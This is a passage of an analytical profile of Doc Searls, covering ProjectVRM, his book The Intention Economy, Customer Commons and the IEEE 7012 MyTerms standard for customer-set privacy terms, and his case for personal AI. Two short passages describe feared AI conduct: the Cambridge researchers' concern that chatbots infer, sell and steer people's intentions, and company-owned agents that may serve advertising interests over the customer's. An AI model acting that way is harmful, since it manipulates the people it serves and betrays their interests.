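The Berkman Center (2012) announced a book about "dozens of companies and development projects" that ProjectVRM had fostered. That number may overstate the project's influence, since some of the firms on one of its lists would have existed without Searls. The list includes data stores such as Mydex, which were close to his idea, but also a mobile phone company, a password manager and several tools for blocking trackers. The intentcasting entries are more telling. Body Shop Bids let drivers upload photographs of a damaged car and collect repair quotes, and RedBeacon offered a similar service for work on the home. Both dealt in local trades, where sellers are usually small and have little power to lock customers in.

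CRM Magazine gave most of its May 2010 issue to VRM, and that August Searls and his colleagues invited VRM and CRM developers to a workshop at Harvard. By his own account, Searls had expected the big CRM firms to welcome the idea, but they showed little interest until 2014. The project's one spin-off was Customer Commons, a nonprofit for publishing customers' own terms.

### The book and its readers

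Harvard Business Review Press published *The Intention Economy: When Customers Take Charge* in May 2012. Searls argued that customers would soon control how companies used their data, run their own loyalty programmes and set their own terms of service. They would tell whole markets what they wanted and what they would pay. In a Wall Street Journal essay that condensed the book, he wrote that sellers would have to treat customers as "complex and fully empowered actors" once enough of them did this. He thought the change had already begun with browser add-ons that block advertisements and trackers.

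Use of ad blockers grew quickly. In August 2013, PageFair, a company that measured ad blocking, reported that up to 30% of web visitors used a blocker, a figure Searls later cited. This is good evidence that people dislike online advertising, but it does little to show that they want to publish their shopping plans.

The book also called online advertising a bubble, and in 2014 Searls said it was "just a matter of time" before it burst. He told Riptide, however, that brand advertising would live forever and that the intention economy would replace direct marketing. In posts from 2026, he still described tracking as the normal basis of online marketing.

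The early reviews of *The Intention Economy* came from people who already shared Searls's interests. Mackin, who edited Personal Data Journal, called ProjectVRM "deep and important" in *The Wealth of Internets* and placed Searls in the tradition of political economy, which considers markets together with the societies around them. John Hagel, a business writer whose own book on the power of "pull" had appeared in 2010, titled his review "The Rise of Vendor Relationship Management". *The Intention Economy* sold fewer copies than *Cluetrain*.

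Chris Messina, a web developer, had raised a more practical difficulty while Searls was still writing. In a post that Searls quoted on the project's blog, Messina said he was a fan of VRM but that "it falls down on the last word: management". A company can pay staff to manage its customers, but few customers want to spend their own time managing suppliers. In effect, Searls replies that good tools would do the managing, as in the change of address, but in 2012 those tools hardly existed. In 2014 he admitted that customers might simply not care, and compared them to a body at rest that tends to stay at rest. He now thinks that AI agents are the first VRM tools with real power.

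Sellers have their own reasons to hold back. Searls argues that they would waste less money on guessing and would receive information from customers that they could never collect themselves. This is plausible for a firm that needs new business. But a company that answers the skier's request has to compete with every other company that answers it, on the skier's terms. A market leader with millions of loyalty-club members has little to gain from that. In his 2014 report, Searls asked what would happen if free customers turned out not to be more valuable than captive ones for most businesses. He also worried that only closed services would succeed. Uber and Lyft, for example, let people request a ride, but nobody could send one request to both.

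### A second meaning

On 30 December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, gave "intention economy" nearly the opposite meaning. Their paper in the Harvard Data Science Review, whose title begins "Beware the Intention Economy" (Conversable Economist, *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy*, 2025), defines it as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted by Fast Company Middle East). They fear that companies will use chatbots to work out what people are planning, sell those predictions and steer the plans. Penn told the University of Cambridge that without regulation there would be "a gold rush for those who target, steer, and sell human intentions".

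In Searls's version of the intention economy, the buyer decides to announce an intention and chooses what to include, while in the Cambridge version a company infers the intention, possibly before the person has decided anything. Searls had used the term eighteen years earlier, but advertisers already try to do what the newer meaning describes.

Searls does not appear to have answered Chaudhary and Penn directly. In a 2026 post on the ProjectVRM blog, "The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy", he restated what he meant by the term. He objects to marketing that treats people's intentions as vague and easy to manipulate, and he calls the assistants that large companies provide "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants". He and the Cambridge researchers largely agree about the danger, but Penn wants regulation, while Searls wants people to own the software that represents them.

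Ownership alone would not distinguish the two versions. The skier's request is a signal of intent, and a rental company that receives it could store it, combine it with others and sell the result. Searls's version works only if the request comes with conditions on what the company may do with it and the company is bound by them.

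## Customer Commons, university posts and personal AI, 2013 to 2026

Searls left it to Customer Commons, ProjectVRM's nonprofit spin-off, to write those conditions. He proposed the organisation in *The Intention Economy* and founded it with Joyce Searls, his wife and business partner. Most accounts, including her profile at the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University, date the founding to 2013, though Searls has also written of working with Customer Commons "since 2012".

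ProjectVRM was an informal group, and some of its members had products to sell. Standard contract terms need a more permanent organisation to maintain them, and companies are unlikely to trust a list kept by a firm that profits from it. Searls's model was Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes standard copyright licences. A photographer picks one of a handful of licences, such as one allowing any use with credit, and anyone who finds the picture knows what they may do with it. Searls uses these licences himself. In his LinkedIn profile, he counts more than 70,000 of his photographs on Flickr, nearly all under permissive licences. Other people have copied more than 1,200 of them to Wikimedia Commons, the picture library behind Wikipedia.

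Privacy terms are harder to get accepted than copyright licences. Copyright law forbids most copying by default, so a Creative Commons licence gives the recipient permission they did not have. A privacy term usually asks a company to stop doing something it already does. Privacy terms are more like copyright licences in the European Union, where a company needs a legal basis to handle personal data and a contract can provide one.

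### MyTerms on a news site

The first Customer Commons agreement, #NoStalking, has been available since 2017. Lawyers and laypeople could read it, but software had no standard way to offer or accept it. IEEE (2026), the engineering association responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, published a standard for this, IEEE 7012-2025. Customer Commons named it MyTerms and registered the trademark.

Suppose a reader opens an article on a news site, having already chosen an agreement from a short public list kept by Customer Commons or another neutral body. The strictest sample agreement for ordinary services, SD-BASE (SD stands for "service delivery"), lets the site use the reader's data only to deliver the page. An agreement forbids everything it does not expressly allow, so the site may not analyse the reader's behaviour, track or profile the reader, or share the data.

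The reader's software, which can be as simple as a browser plug-in, checks whether the site's software supports the standard. If it does, the reader's software offers SD-BASE before the two exchange any other data. The site can accept, decline or propose one other agreement from the list. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and store identical copies with the date, time and a contract number. The reader's terms then override the site's terms of use and privacy policy.

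If the site wants to count how many people finish the article, it can reply with SD-BASE-A, which adds analytics. The reader's software will accept if the reader has approved SD-BASE-AT as a second choice, because SD-BASE-AT allows analytics as well as tracking by the site itself. If the site also wants to build a profile of the reader, the software will refuse, and the exchange will end because the standard allows only one counter-offer.

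When a site declines, the reader's software keeps a record of the refusal, which the reader can show to anyone. A site that follows the standard may not shut people out of free or public pages because it rejects their terms. Presumably the site's own terms then apply.

SD-BASE appears to allow brand advertising, but not advertising based on what a particular reader has looked at. Searls also imagines the reader's software then arranging a small payment or a subscription, which would revive the idea behind EmanciPay.

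Another sample agreement, PDC-INTENT, covers the skier who wants to rent a car. Under it, a rental company may use the request to make an offer but may not profile the skier or pass the data on. Each contract has only two parties, so the skier's software would need a separate agreement with every company that received the request.

The stored copy proves what a company promised but not whether it kept the promise. A reader who suspected tracking would still need technical evidence and a lawyer or regulator willing to take a case worth very little on its own. The copy must also include an IP address, which identifies an internet connection, so each agreement gives the site a lasting record of the visit.

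### Cookie notices and Global Privacy Control

With a cookie notice, the site writes the terms and the visitor clicks a button. Any record stays with the site, so the visitor has no evidence in a dispute. The introduction to the standard traces this arrangement to what the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler described in 1943 as "contracts of adhesion", standard forms that a customer can only accept. Kessler thought companies needed such forms to deal with many customers. The working group responds that software now lets one customer deal with many companies in the same way.

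Searls is much harsher about cookie notices. On the ProjectVRM blog he writes, without giving figures, that most sites ignore people's choices and that many set cookies before anyone has chosen. His underlying objection is that the advertising technology business makes its money by watching people without their consent, so it will always treat privacy as a fault to work around and fines as a cost of doing business. He calls ad blocking the biggest boycott in human history. According to his biography at TWiT, a podcast network, he has written more than 150 pieces against tracking since 2007.

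Global Privacy Control is a signal that a browser sends to every site, asking it not to sell or share the visitor's data. California's privacy rules require the companies they cover to honour the signal, so the working group's objection that it is only a request, which website operators can ignore, is wrong there. The signal does not cover what a site does with data for its own purposes, and it does not give the visitor a signed promise. Its great practical advantage is that the site does not have to agree to anything. Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, had no such legal backing, and the group developing it disbanded in January 2019.

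### Searls's part in the standard

Searls says the IEEE approached Customer Commons in 2017 and offered to host the work. The IEEE authorised the project on 6 December 2017, approved the text on 4 November 2025 and published it on 20 January 2026. Searls calls this nine years of work, though a little over eight years passed between authorisation and publication.

Searls chaired the working group, which had 21 members when it finished. He may not have been chair from the beginning, since in a post from before the standard was published he wrote of the group "that I now chair". Mary Hodder edited the standard. Searls describes Iain Henderson, who had long argued for data services that work for individuals, as one of its authors. Searls is not listed among the 23 people who voted in the final ballot.

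IEEE's approval of a standard means less than it might seem to. IEEE runs the process and publishes the result, but it does not test whether the standard works or whether the judgments in it are sound, and nobody has to use it.

The standard also requires the list of agreements to have a neutral keeper that does not depend economically on their use. Searls calls Customer Commons "disinterested", which may be true financially, but it campaigns for customers, and Henderson, Hodder and both Searlses have belonged to both it and the working group. A company's lawyers might reasonably want a different keeper, which the standard permits.

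### Why would a company agree?

Searls acknowledges that this is one of the first questions people ask about MyTerms. A news site that depends on tracked advertising would lose income by accepting SD-BASE, and would gain only a reader who was coming anyway.

He answers that companies would save money on cookie notices, face less legal risk and stand out from their competitors. But a site would have to keep its consent system for everyone who did not use MyTerms, so most of the savings would come only after most visitors had switched.

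He also returns to his older argument that customers will volunteer information that companies cannot get by tracking them. He quotes a more detailed version from Nitin Badjatia, a customer-software veteran on the Customer Commons board, who imagines software that reports to a company why a customer bought a product, whether it solved the problem and which competing products the customer is considering. A manufacturer might value this information highly, but SD-BASE alone provides none of it. A news site also has much less use for it than a company that sells complicated products to the same people for years, so MyTerms is least attractive to the publishers whose tracking Searls most wants to stop.

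A law could give websites the reason they lack to respond to MyTerms. The European Commission has proposed adding an Article 88b to its data protection law, which would require websites to respect the choices people express through software in a standard form. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising industry's trade body, wants the article deleted. Searls wants it widened to include contracts, and MyTerms in particular. He wrote in the same post that no amount of regulatory oversight would fix the advertising business. Still, a legal duty to respond to MyTerms would probably do more for its adoption than any of his commercial arguments.

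So far the work has been preparation. In October 2025, MediaPost's *Have You Ever Heard Of 'My Terms?'* reported from a ProjectVRM meeting that the organisers hoped for full deployment by 2030, and described much of the discussion as "aspirational". Customer Commons held a launch in London on 28 January 2026. It is setting up a MyTerms Alliance based in Europe with MyData Global, another nonprofit, and Searls considers Consumer Reports a natural ally. *Extension for IEEE P7012 (P7012)*, by Esteves, Pandit and Henderson, provides a vocabulary that lets software describe the agreements consistently. The agreements were still drafts in spring 2026. As of late 2026, no website or company is publicly known to accept MyTerms from its visitors.

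Customer Commons also lacks money. In April 2026 Searls wrote that it still had to build a working organisation, and he looked at how Creative Commons had done so. Creative Commons started with $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation and, by his estimate, ran on $1 million to $3 million a year from 2005. He thought Customer Commons would need about one and a half times as much to allow for inflation. The same post lists older ideas for Customer Commons, including a trade show where customers would run the booths, companies would attend as guests, and complaining would not be allowed.

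### Fellowships and visiting posts

Searls has had connections with four universities, but his biographies mention no paid faculty post at any of them. A fellow is a member of a research centre, paid or unpaid. Searls's fellowship at Harvard ended in 2010, and he has since been an alumnus fellow there, meaning a former fellow who keeps the connection. A visiting scholar is a guest who usually works mainly elsewhere.

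His longest appointment is at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he has been a fellow of the Center for Information Technology and Society (CITS) since April 2006. There he studies the internet as infrastructure and the decline of over-the-air broadcasting, a field he knows from once making a living estimating how far radio signals would carry. He and David Weinberger had already argued in *Cluetrain* and a later essay, *World of Ends*, that the internet is a public good. He called himself a visiting scholar at the centre in a note for a Mozilla event, while CITS lists him as "PostDoc Research Fellow". The latter title is probably just a category on its website, because the only degree his biographies mention is from Guilford College.

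From 2012 to 2014 he was a visiting scholar at New York University's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute, attached to its Studio 20 programme. His biographies list no course or publication from those years.

Searls became a visiting scholar at the Ostrom Workshop in September 2019, a month after Linux Journal closed. The workshop studies how communities manage shared resources, the subject for which Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics. He and Joyce Searls host its "Beyond the Web" talks, which are now about human and artificial intelligence. One speaker was Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar who has worked on AdNauseam. This browser tool clicks on every advertisement it blocks so that trackers collect no useful data. Searls recommends the tool, which, unlike MyTerms, works without the consent of the companies involved.

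### Personal and corporate AI

At DWeb Camp in California in June 2023, Searls (2023) set personal AI against corporate AI in *The Coming War of the Bots*. He argued that most of the real intelligence in a market is in customers' lives and minds, and that companies can only guess at it through their tracking systems. He had made the same argument in *The Intention Economy*, but now AI would do the managing for the customer.

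Searls uses "personal AI" to mean AI that a person owns or controls and that works for that person alone. In a 2025 post on the ProjectVRM blog, he listed what he wanted his own to manage, including health records from more than twenty providers, travel, subscriptions, old work for clients, and the viewing data that his Samsung and Roku televisions collect but he cannot see. He gave the list to ChatGPT, which proposed a set of folders and some programs to run on a spare laptop. He published the answers and asked readers to correct any mistakes. A large company's AI was already useful for this task, but he had to describe his affairs to that company to get help.

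In May 2024 Searls became "Chief Intention Officer" of Kwaai, a volunteer laboratory that builds open-source personal AI. Its founder, Reza Rassool, also belonged to the MyTerms working group. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, agreed with a post in which Searls said that OpenAI and Google offered only a personalised service of their own. But Downes was disappointed to find that the post was "mostly an advertisement for Kwaai".

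The journalist Blankenhorn (2024), in *Thoughts on Kwaai*, shared the laboratory's ideals but called it "just a call to action" after nearly eighteen months. He thought it needed a more realistic mission, and suggested that African programmers could make money by building small agents for particular tasks. He also thought large language models were a dead end. That view now looks wrong, but his doubt about Kwaai does not depend on it. Searls wrote in 2026 that AI agents truly owned and operated by individuals did not yet exist.

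Searls (2026) was even franker about the timetable in an essay for a report on human resilience in the age of AI. The report dates the essay to January, but Searls says in it that he is writing on 2 February. He wrote that personal AI was as hard to imagine as personal computing was in 1976, and "no less necessary and inevitable". He also admitted that his ten-year forecast, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2012, had been wrong, and that he did not expect to see either personal AI or the intention economy succeed in his lifetime. Three months earlier, the MyTerms group had been aiming for 2030.

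In June 2026 Searls published a long essay claiming that "Big AI will never be personal AI" (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 6/26/2026*). One of his reasons is that a large company's system is full of everyone else's material and is no place for a person's own. This reason has become less convincing because large companies' assistants can now read a user's email and calendar if the user connects them.

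His other reason is stronger. An agent that books a hotel, moves money or grants limited use of health data creates relationships, which need delegated authority, records and remedies when something goes wrong. If the agent belongs to a company that also sells advertising or takes a share of the sale, the company's interests may conflict with the customer's, and the customer cannot inspect or overrule the agent.

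This shows that the agent must answer only to the customer, but not that the customer must own it. People rely on lawyers they do not own because the law requires lawyers to be loyal to their clients. The MyTerms standard likewise allows an outside service to provide a person's agent, as long as that person alone controls it and it is responsible to nobody else. A large company could in principle offer such an agent, though it would have to give up much of its control over the product.

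The economist Arnold Kling reads the June essay as making a more modest claim than its slogan suggests. He takes Searls to mean that people will want a "personal AI closet" for private information in addition to the general models, which contain a great deal of information that their users lack. Searls has similarly allowed that individuals may well rent or borrow models from the giants, as long as their agents run in their own environments. His favourite example is Pete Kaminski, who spoke in the Indiana series about the small team of AI assistants he works with every day. Their memories and working files stay on Kaminski's own machine, but the models they use run in the cloud.
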